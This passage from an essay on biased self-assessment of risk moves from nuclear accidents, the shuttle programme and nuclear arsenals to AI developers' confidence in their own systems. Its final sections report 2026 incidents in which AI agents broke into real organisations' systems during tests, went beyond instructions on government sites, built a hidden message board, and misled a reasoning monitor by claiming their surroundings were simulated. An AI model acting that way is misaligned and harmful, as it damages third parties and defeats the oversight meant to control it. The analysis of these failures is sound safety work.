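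Later descriptions of the two accidents sometimes fit the pattern that Malle found. The Heritage Foundation's *Three Mile Island and Chernobyl*, which argues that today's reactors are safe, describes the misleading indicator that confused the American operators, but it introduces the Soviet crew as engineers with little background in reactor physics. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the paper gives a reason for the American mistake and points to a deficiency in the Soviet crew. The Soviet crew also had reasons for what they did, such as needing to finish a test and not having been adequately warned about what their control rods could do.

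The same article lists improvements in American regulation, such as having at least two government inspectors work at each plant. Inspectors may well make a plant safer, but they wouldn't necessarily have realised that an indicator was misleading at four in the morning, when the Three Mile Island accident began. The list also includes an industry organisation that shares information between plants, which addresses the failure to pass on the lesson from Ohio much more directly.

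### Fukushima

Japan could have learned from both accidents and from more recent warnings about flooding. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety pumps. Yet Japanese safety guidelines said plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all alternating-current power, because workers could be expected to restore the power lines or emergency generators. The IAEA's 2015 report on Fukushima concluded that people in Japan had widely assumed the country's plants were so safe that an accident on that scale was unthinkable.

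On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The tsunami that followed flooded emergency generators and knocked out most of the plant's backup power, and three reactors melted down. A reliable grid would prevent many power failures, but it could not have protected the generators from the tsunami.

The Japanese parliament's independent commission reported in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was man-made, foreseeable and preventable. The plant's owner, TEPCO, and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, though the main reactor buildings stood only about 10 metres above the sea. The company asked for more study and did not build new defences in time.

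Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the commission's chairman, called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed features of Japanese culture such as reflexive obedience. This unflattering explanation of his own country's accident counts against the idea that nations always excuse themselves. But blaming a whole culture can also spare the people who made the decisions, and it gives foreign operators an easy reason to ignore the accident.

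The Onagawa plant, owned by another Japanese company, is a problem for the cultural explanation. It was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than TEPCO's plant, and the tsunami there was about 13 metres high, but its main buildings stood almost 15 metres above the sea. It kept enough power to shut down safely. If Onagawa's owner had said before 2011 that its plant was safer from tsunamis than TEPCO's, it would have been right, and anyone could have checked the claim by comparing the heights of the two sites.

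## Carrying the findings from individuals to organisations and states

Evidence that individuals are biased doesn't by itself show that a company or a state is. A driver judges her control on her own, but TEPCO's judgement that Fukushima Daiichi was safe enough passed through engineers, managers and regulators. Such a process could remove an individual's error or amplify it.

### How a person's bias becomes a state's

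An individual's bias carries over to an organisation or state most easily when one person makes the decisions. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that many new nuclear powers have "personalist" regimes, in which a single ruler faces few checks from institutions or public opinion. These rulers value loyalty over competence in their advisers. If such a ruler has illusions about his weapons, the people around him may not know enough to correct him or may be afraid to do so.

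Most organisations judge risk in groups, and a group can cancel out its members' errors only if those errors differ. Suppose a reactor has a 10% chance of a serious accident, and ten advisers estimate it. They all guess four percentage points too low because they trust the same safeguards, and each also makes a random error of about three points. Averaging their estimates shrinks the random error to about one point but does not reduce the shared error. The committee will estimate about 6%, and its members may feel surer of this than they would have alone.

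*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, reported three large experiments on how groups handle shared biases that matter in foreign policy, such as disliking a peace proposal because the enemy made it. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did no better. The experiments didn't cover the illusion of control, and the participants weren't officials with intelligence agencies to consult. But the results make it harder to argue that discussion removes bias. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a study of overconfidence in war, says that individual biases appear to get worse in groups, organisations and states.

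Promotion can make an organisation optimistic even if its members, on average, aren't. A company might have ten equally able managers whose estimates of a plant's risk average the correct 10%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If it promotes whoever is most confident in the plant, its new head will on average put the risk at about 5.4%. McDermott cites the political scientist Stephen Rosen's similar argument that exaggerated confidence may have helped tyrants win power, so they learn to trust their instincts even against the evidence.

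Organisations can also gain from sounding optimistic. A space agency that admits its rockets are dangerous may lose its budget, and a company that admits the same of its products may lose customers. An organisation's published risk estimate can therefore be lower than anyone inside it believes. Outsiders who rely on the figure will be misled, although this isn't strictly a bias, because nobody has misjudged the risk.

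### Companies judging their own security

Some of the most direct evidence comes from computer security, where researchers have asked executives to compare their own firm's risk with other firms'. Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2012), in *Unrealistic optimism on information security management*, surveyed executives in charge of information systems and found comparative optimism: they rated their own firm's risk as lower than other firms'. The gap was larger when the other firm was distant and shared less information with them. It was also related to how controllable they thought the threats were.

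The effect of distance could arise because executives find it easier to think badly of strangers, which would be an error in judging the other firm, or because they know less about a firm that tells them little. Like most studies of comparative optimism, the survey can't show whether the executives were mistaken.

In an earlier study, *I Am Fine but You Are Not*, the same researchers (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2005) asked 248 business students with jobs to rate risk and control on scales from 1 to 7.

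| Average rating | Own system | A friend's system | An average other person's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Control | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Participants who felt more control over their own system rated its risk lower. In the study's statistical model, they also rated other people's risk higher, which would mean that feeling in control widens the gap between the two ratings by shifting both. But this second result depends on the model's adjustments. The simple correlation between people's felt control over their own system and the risk they assigned to others was only 0.02 for a friend and 0.12 for an average person.

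These students were rating their own computers, so the study is closer to the research on drivers than to a company's official assessment. It also describes a 2004 survey by AOL and the National Cyber Security Alliance, in which technicians interviewed 329 computer users and then scanned their machines. People had more viruses and spyware than they thought and updated their protection less often than they thought, so some of their confidence was mistaken.

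Surveys of companies show a similar pattern, though they are weaker evidence. In one that Vijayan (2014) described, 52% of respondents placed their company's security in the top fifth, including 15% who placed it in the top tenth. As with the drivers, no more than 40% could claim a place in the top fifth if companies were unbiased and did so only when they had at least an even chance of deserving it. However, companies that answer surveys about security may be better protected than those that don't.

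Executives may also be more confident than the people who do the work. Security Magazine's *Executive overconfidence is a security risk* reported that Netsparker, which sells security software, and Dimensional Research had surveyed professionals from 382 organisations. Three quarters of executives believed their organisation scanned all its web applications for weaknesses, but nearly half of security staff said theirs didn't. Unless the two groups worked for quite different organisations, many of the executives were probably wrong.

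Executives may be confident partly because bad news doesn't reach them. IT Brew's *Execs feel good about their data protection strategy* (2024) reported that 86% of 250 business leaders were confident or extremely confident that their company was doing everything possible to protect customer data. An IT professional suggested that the leaders might not know about all the near misses.

This complicates the distinction between bias and poor information. An executive who reads a filtered report fairly makes a mistake because she lacks information. But the organisation's own staff know the missing facts, and the organisation has failed to use them. The organisation as a whole has therefore misjudged itself, even if no executive has misjudged herself.

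### The shuttle's two failure rates

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers estimating a higher risk than managers did. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

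Feynman also described how a range safety officer had taken an outside view, starting from the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman accepted that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but doubted that the technology of the time could reach 1 in 1,000.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before the fleet retired in 2011. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, but less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. The engineers may have been optimistic too, since a later NASA reconstruction put the risk of the early flights at about 1 in 10.

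Feynman suggested that the managers might have given their figure to assure the government of NASA's perfection and keep the money coming, or that they might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers that they lacked information the engineers had. He couldn't establish from his interviews how much each contributed.

The night before the Challenger launch offers some evidence that a person's job can itself affect how they judge risk. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, at first recommended against launching. He changed his recommendation after a senior colleague told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, although the data had not changed. But NASA had been pressing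 the company to reconsider, so he may have given in without coming to think the launch was safer.

The shuttle case shows how much an organisation's estimate of its own risk can depend on who gives it. It doesn't demonstrate an own-other gap, because none of these people was comparing the shuttle with a rival's spacecraft. But someone who compared the managers' figure with an engineer's estimate for a foreign rocket could conclude that the shuttle was a thousand times safer, even if the two were equally dangerous.

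### Confidence about war

States have often gone to war expecting to win easily. Dominic Johnson, McDermott and colleagues looked for the same confidence in a 2006 experiment where people played the leaders of two countries disputing a diamond deposit. Before playing, participants predicted how well they would do compared with the others. They were overconfident on average, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Both tendencies were stronger among men.

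The predictions could be checked against results, which is a strength. But the players risked no lives and had no generals or legislature to answer to. The link between confidence and attack is also only a correlation. Someone who likes attacking may plan to attack and then predict success because of the plan.

In *Why Hawks Win*, a 2007 article in *Foreign Policy*, Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that psychologists had documented and concluded that all of them made leaders more receptive to hawks, who prefer force to concessions. For example, a leader with an illusion of control will expect a war to go as planned, and one who attributes a rival's actions to hostility will miss the fear behind them. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledged that hawks can be right, as British hawks were about Hitler in the 1930s.

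Critics of this kind of argument object that states are not individuals and that biases may cancel out when people decide together. In experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, three of the biases linked to hawkishness persisted despite group discussion, which partly answers this objection. The argument's conclusion also depends on which biases it includes. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer inaction and the status quo, which should often favour doves. A leader who overestimates her influence may also expect too much from negotiations as well as from war.

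McDermott's essay applies several of these findings to nuclear weapons and new military technology. She argues that the risk of conflict rises when both sides think their technology is superior. Her account of the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own projects to go faster and better than they do, bears more directly on the own-other gap. Some experiments suggest that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not how long other people's will, because they judge their own tasks by their plans instead of their past record. A government could likewise judge its own arsenal by its safety procedures and a rival's by its history of accidents, and see a difference even if both countries had the same procedures and history.

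She also cites a contrary finding that people tend to overestimate how well they did on difficult tasks but still think they did worse than others. Keeping thousands of nuclear weapons safe for decades is surely difficult. If this pattern carried over, governments would overrate their own safety but think their rivals were even safer, and they rarely say that. Perhaps the task seems easy to them because nothing terrible has happened so far.

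McDermott's evidence about leaders consists mostly of examples she chose knowing how they ended. She cites President Putin's expectation that Russia would win its war in Ukraine within days. But she also describes how President Carter, frustrated by his secretary of state's opposition to a hostage rescue in Iran, held the decisive meetings while the secretary was out of town. Carter led a democracy with strong institutions but got around them for this decision. Personalist rulers may well be more prone to such errors, but the difference looks like one of degree.

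### Safe in our hands

Nuclear weapons are the main historical case of states trusting themselves with a technology they fear in others' hands. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson made the best-known criticism of this attitude in a 1999 article, *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination*. He argued that Western experts consider their own countries rational and disciplined enough to have nuclear weapons, but consider poorer countries too impulsive. He called this "nuclear orientalism", after the literary critic Edward Said's account of how the West imagined the East as its opposite.

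In *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?*, Gusterson (2006) restated the argument that the four usual objections to poorer countries having nuclear weapons all assume that "we" can be trusted and "they" can't. These objections are that poorer countries can't afford the weapons, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lack the technical skill to keep the weapons safe, and that their governments are too immature. Gusterson found this assumption on the left as well as the right. Even Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked for disarmament for decades, said that more responsible countries needed nuclear weapons to deter Third World nations from using them.

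In his best rebuttals, Gusterson checks whether a supposed difference is real. Commentators had said that India and Pakistan were in more danger than the superpowers because missiles could travel between them in a few minutes, while American and Soviet missiles took half an hour. Gusterson replied that the superpowers had lived with short warning times too, since the half hour applied only to long-range missiles launched from land. Submarines could fire from close to the enemy's coast, and the United States had once based Jupiter missiles near the Soviet Union.

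Some of his other examples are less convincing. In a 2017 talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he criticised the arms control expert William Potter for writing that public opposition could restrain countries such as Japan and Sweden but would matter less in many developing countries. Gusterson answered that Britain, France and the United States had all built the bomb without any democratic debate. This is a good point about those three countries, but Potter's examples were Japan and Sweden, and Sweden did abandon its nuclear weapons programme after a long public argument.

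The talk also gives an example of the lopsided explanations described earlier. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a research organisation, said India had tested them for domestic politics and national pride, not security. Gusterson pointed out that India borders China, which has nuclear weapons. India may well have acted out of pride too, but Krepon's explanation left out the reason Indian officials would have given first.

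Gusterson had studied the confident side at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. He told Guernica that he spent two years sharing houses with people who worked there, attending local churches and joining the laboratory's sports teams. Someone there gave him a pamphlet warning that smaller nations with deep grievances might lack the restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union had shown.

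According to *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), MIT Technology Review's review of his book on Livermore, he thought the scientists' confidence came from nuclear testing. Each test involved enormous technical obstacles, and overcoming them strengthened the scientists' shared belief that competent people could control the weapons. They came to feel the same mastery over deterrence, and many of them thought that nobody would ever use their bombs.

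If he is right, the scientists treated evidence about one kind of control as evidence about another. A successful test shows that a bomb explodes when its designers want it to. It shows much less about whether a bomb will stay intact in a plane crash, and almost nothing about what a frightened president will do. Chatham House, a British research institute, has a related worry that military exercises may make personnel too confident that they could use a few small nuclear weapons without starting an all-out war.

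Gusterson's fieldwork is good evidence of how the scientists saw their work, but he had no comparison group, and people who had never attended a test might have been just as confident. He also didn't measure anyone's risk estimates, so his work can't show how large the own-other gap was or how much of it was a mistake. His quotations show that many Western experts drew the distinction, but they could have had good or bad reasons for doing so.

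### Learning the wrong lesson from Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the closest the world is known to have come to nuclear war. Pelopidas (2017) argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that it is dangerous to treat both governments' survival as proof that competent leaders can manage such a crisis. He traces overconfidence in the manageability of nuclear crises to three failures to learn from research on how hard they are to predict and control.

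His main case is France, where he found some sources of this overconfidence to be especially strong. France had tested a bomb in 1960 but didn't yet have a nuclear force in service, so its leaders watched the crisis from outside. Pelopidas used unpublished French documents to examine how they experienced it and how French interpretations of it later changed. He challenges the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. If he is right, the leaders of a nuclear-armed state can live through a crisis without acquiring the fear that is supposed to keep them careful.

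Pelopidas also wants researchers to take luck seriously, and the history of the crisis supports him. According to Chatham House, President Kennedy's military advisers kept pushing for an invasion of Cuba, partly because they underestimated the number of Soviet troops there. The island had about 42,000, several times the American estimate, and they were armed with battlefield nuclear weapons. Kennedy's caution mattered a great deal, but neither he nor his advisers knew how dangerous an invasion would have been.

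One peaceful ending is weak evidence about who was in control. Suppose that well-managed crises end peacefully 95% of the time and badly managed ones 70% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking that good and bad management are equally likely should, after a peaceful ending, be only 58% confident that the crisis was well managed.

Pelopidas thinks the danger grew when the last senior witness of the crisis died. Chatham House notes that Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reached a turning point only when each became more worried about losing control of events. If so, the leaders' doubts about their own control helped save them, and later leaders who remember only the success may lack those doubts. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) list accidents and lapses in self-control among the sources of risk when states threaten each other with nuclear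 war. Good locks on the weapons would help with accidents but wouldn't stop a leader from acting in anger.

France is only one case, and Pelopidas chose it partly because its overconfidence was so clear. Other nuclear states may have learned more from the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link after it, which suggests that they didn't think they had handled everything well.

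### Where arsenals do differ

Some arsenals are safer than others, and a person who says so may have good evidence. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons in Europe with coded locks, called permissive action links, to stop anyone from using them without authorisation. Britain was slower, and until the late 1990s Royal Air Force crews armed some of their nuclear bombs with a key like the one for a bicycle lock. The coded locks reduced the risk of unauthorised use, but this example compares two close Western allies.

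Warnings about other countries can also be specific enough to check. *Menace* (2002) describes a 1997 article by the nuclear expert Bruce Blair and former senator Sam Nunn, who argued that budget cuts had left Russia's nuclear forces so weak that they might not survive a first strike. They said Russia therefore relied on launching its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, even though its warning systems were faulty. Worse sensors and less time to decide would put any country in greater danger, so this explanation doesn't depend on Russians being reckless.

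The Hoover Institution made a similar case about countries seeking nuclear weapons, most of which it considered unstable. A government could lose control of its arsenal in a coup or in fighting between factions. That could plausibly lead to disaster, and it would be less likely in a country where power changes hands peacefully. But a faulty computer could report a false attack in a stable country too.

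McDermott's point about personalist rulers suggests a real difference in safety, since a leader's errors are more dangerous if nobody can overrule him. Gusterson replies that an American president also has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and he quotes President Nixon's boast that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead in 25 minutes. American institutions therefore do more to prevent a badly judged conventional war, which usually takes months to prepare, than a badly judged nuclear launch.

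### What the American files show

The United States has released far more about its nuclear accidents than most nuclear states, and the files are hard to reconcile with its officials' confidence. The Pentagon's public list has 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a study by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' safety devices, which counted at least 1,200 weapons involved in significant incidents and accidents between 1950 and early 1968. Many of those incidents were minor, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but anyone who relied on the public list would have had a much more favourable view of the safety record.

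In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. As one of them fell, it went through several of the steps needed for a nuclear explosion. In a 1969 memo made public in 2013, Parker Jones, a safety expert at Sandia, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He thought such a switch could easily fail. Other specialists have disputed how close the bomb came to exploding.

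Warning systems failed too. On 9 November 1979, American screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found no missiles and stood down. The incident was both a failure of the computers and a success for the officers. An American who stressed the officers' skill in 1979 but cited the Soviet false alarm of 1983 as proof of shoddy equipment would be applying a double standard, since a Soviet officer also judged that alarm to be false.

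As at NASA, some of the people closest to the technology were less confident than those in charge. Engineers at Sandia spent years pressing for better protection against fire, lightning and crashes, and by 1974 their laboratory was formally urging the government to modify or retire older weapons. The Air Force kept one of the missiles that worried them on its alert bombers until 1990. American weapons did become much safer, but officials had expressed confidence in them long before the improvements were made.

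These records show that the United States had less control over its weapons than it claimed, but not that its arsenal was more dangerous than anyone else's. The Soviet Union disclosed much less about its own accidents, so a longer American list may partly reflect greater openness. Judging the two countries only by their published accidents would penalise the United States for disclosing more.

The size of the arsenals also matters. The United States had about 20,000 nuclear weapons on average between 1950 and 1980 and 32 listed accidents, or roughly one for every 19,000 weapons kept for a year. At that rate, a country with 170 weapons, about as many as Pakistan is thought to have, would have a serious accident about every 110 years and a 78% chance of having none in its first 28 years.

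The true rate for a small arsenal could be higher or lower. Many of the American accidents involved bombers carrying live weapons, a practice that smaller nuclear powers have mostly avoided, but those countries may have had less money for safety and less experience with it. India and Pakistan have reported no serious nuclear weapons accidents since their tests in 1998, and on these figures they probably wouldn't have had one yet even if their weapons were as accident-prone as America's used to be.

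## Judging AI developers' confidence in their own systems

Distrust of other developers helped create three of America's leading AI companies. OpenAI's founders didn't want Google to build powerful AI first. Seven of OpenAI's leaders later left and founded Anthropic. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and then started a rival, xAI. He also sued OpenAI, and the case, which went to trial in spring 2026, made many of the founders' private messages public.

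### Why the founders wanted their own companies

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. At his trial against Altman, Musk traced OpenAI's founding to a conversation with Google co-founder Larry Page. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reported his claim that Page had called him a speciesist for putting humanity's survival above AI's.

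OpenAI's founders soon became suspicious of each other. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, reported that Musk first sought a majority stake in the company and four of its seven board seats. Musk testified that his share would have shrunk as other shareholders joined.

In September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk. They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things as well as people can.) They therefore thought OpenAI shouldn't have a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. They also told Sam Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement.

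Anthropic and xAI began with claims about safety too. Amodei has said that he and his colleagues left OpenAI believing that AI would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not make it safe. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI built to understand the universe would be safe because it would find humanity too interesting to wipe out.

The founders' claims could all be true if OpenAI was safer than Google and both Anthropic and xAI were safer than OpenAI. The accusations at the trial could also both be true. Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported that Musk's side and Altman's each accused the other man of trying to control OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever had doubts about both men in 2017.

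Musk applied a double standard. As Axios pointed out in *The death of AI idealism* (2026), he asked the jury to distrust OpenAI's profit motive while running a for-profit competitor. The judge remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described.

The jury sided with OpenAI, but the verdict is not evidence of which company is safer. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk knew about and supported the plans for a for-profit arm, and that he sued too late.

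### Fear of a rival's power

Much of the fear in these emails is about who would hold power, which is different from thinking that a rival can't control its AI. Hassabis could become a dictator only if DeepMind's AI obeyed him, so someone who fears that outcome is assuming that DeepMind would control its system well.

A founder could judge a rival's AI to be much riskier than his own without thinking that his engineers are any better. Suppose he gives each company's AI a 10% chance of escaping control, and thinks there is a 15% chance that the rival would use its AI to seize power but only a 1% chance that he would. He then puts the total risk at 25% for the rival and 11% for himself, and the whole 14-point gap comes from his opinion of the people in charge.

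A developer may be right that his intentions are good, but people tend to overrate their character more than their abilities. Good intentions also wouldn't help much if developers lost control of a system.

Altman testified that OpenAI's founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". The main check on him at OpenAI was a nonprofit board that could dismiss him, and it did so in 2023. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board's reasons included concerns about his honesty and his resistance to its oversight. He soon returned, and Toner and another director lost their seats. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the board had less control over him in practice than its formal power to dismiss him implied.

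### What outside graders found

Seven researchers and policy experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They looked at public evidence, such as test results and safety policies, and at the companies' answers to a survey. The institute averaged their grades on a scale that goes up to 4.3. The "existential safety" grade covers a company's plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control.

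| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F |

The other four companies scored below 0.9 overall, and all of them got an F for existential safety.

Anthropic ranked above OpenAI overall, which its staff could cite as evidence that their company is safer. But its lead came from areas such as governance and information sharing, and the two companies got the same grade for existential safety, the category that matters most for loss of control. The grades give Musk less reason for confidence in his own company, which scored far below the Google laboratory he had feared.

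The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, so it isn't neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, says AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the graders are also very worried about advanced AI. A strict panel would probably lower every company's grade without changing the order much, so the ranking is more reliable than the number of Fs.

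Some indicators could also affect the companies' ranking. One rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so they may have safeguards that the graders never saw. Mistral also objected that the index penalises companies that let customers run and modify their models, even though those customers can add their own safety controls.

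ZURB, a design company, reported on another ranking, in which Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on their published plans for containing an AI that escapes. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, largely because it had paused some work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta came last. A company may have a plan that it hasn't published, partly because its lawyers worry that customers could sue over a broken promise. Still, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can each accurately cite a ranking that favours their own company.

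The companies' promises are a poor substitute for such grades. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems came close to specified danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, so a company that thinks badly of its competitors can find a reason to continue.

### Testing control in 2026

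The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grades don't reflect the incidents that several companies disclosed that summer. These incidents are a better test of control than a written policy because they show what happened when something went wrong.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed that its models could behave this badly.

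The company later found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But it had run the tests without those filters, as is standard for this kind of test. In the earlier formula for warranted risk, the filters had a high success rate but a rate of use of zero, so they prevented none of the incidents.

One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the worst incident even if it had been running. It reads the model's reasoning, and the repeated claims there that the model's surroundings were simulated were enough to mislead it. Other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably detected this behaviour when Anthropic tested them.

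Anthropic also knew less about its own record than it thought. It didn't find one of the incidents, which happened in January, until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident, and it later widened the search to about 481 million. Until the company found the incident, employees who thought its record was cleaner than it was may have lacked information rather than been biased.

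The company then recreated parts of the worst incident to see whether its models would do the same. The model responsible took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. This is real progress, but the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the lower figure means for the real world.

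OpenAI had similar trouble when its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company stopped training its latest models in September, its second pause in three months, after finding that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

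The pause lasted until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI clearly had control over whether to continue training, but much less over what its agents did while they were running. Confidence that it could pause training therefore doesn't justify confidence that it could control its agents.

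Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. At least four leading developers therefore had less control in 2026 than they assumed when they set up their tests. Since people with little control tend to overestimate it, these developers' confidence needs checking, but the incidents don't show which company's confidence is least justified.

Counting incidents doesn't settle that either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's higher count may partly reflect more or harder tests, which give a model more chances to misbehave. The Hugging Face attack looks worse for OpenAI, and Altman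 called it the most severe event the company had seen.

### How the companies explained their failures

In July, Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the simulation. This was the more flattering explanation, because it put most of the blame on the test arrangements. In September, the company said that its models had also been at fault, because they had ignored or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly kept pursuing their tasks.

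A company with a strong self-serving bias would probably have kept the first explanation. It was partly true, since disconnecting the tests from the internet would have prevented the incidents. It also would have let Anthropic blame the other organisation that built the tests. Anthropic instead admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed, and gave METR, an independent AI evaluator, access to its transcripts and staff to investigate further.

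Anthropic stressed that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. Many agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, and researchers later discovered that the agents had built their own message board. This difference makes Anthropic's incidents less alarming, but a single agent was still able to break in.

### Insiders who doubt their own systems

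Many AI developers don't think their own systems are safe, contrary to what we would expect if they had a simple optimism bias. More than two dozen sources told Mills about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be solved, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

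These sources are a selected group, since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Nobody knows what share of the staff agrees with them. But some people have said similar things under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear privately. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

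If Coxon is right, the companies' public statements make their leaders seem more confident than they are. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that concern rises with seniority, the reverse of what Feynman found at NASA. However, several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. Both reports could be true if the most worried senior people are researchers rather than managers.

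Developers' comparisons with rivals could still be biased. The researcher in Fortune also said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. People tend to misjudge others' risk more than their own, so even employees who are realistic about their own company may judge its rivals too harshly.

Some staff want to keep the most powerful models inside the company and not release them. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it assumes that a model is safer when only its developer can use it. Unreleased models caused some of the summer's worst incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

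### Money, hiring and private information

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial reason to sound safe. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks. But they can also gain from sounding worried, because a dangerous model is presumably a powerful one. After Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, an analyst in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* mocked the disclosure as a boast that Anthropic had outdone OpenAI.

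Financial motives can therefore explain almost anything a company says about risk, which makes that explanation hard to test. The sacrifices companies make are more informative. OpenAI gave up training time when it paused, and Anthropic says it delayed training a recent model to improve security. But The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported that both companies released their most powerful models yet in the same two weeks that they published warnings about the speed of AI progress.

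Hiring could lead each laboratory's staff to claim that their own laboratory is safer, even if everyone were honest and nobody changed their mind after joining. Suppose two laboratories each have a true risk of 20%. Everyone in the field estimates each laboratory's risk separately and is equally likely to say 10% or 30%, so the estimates are right on average. People then join the laboratory they think is safer, or choose at random if they rate the two equally.

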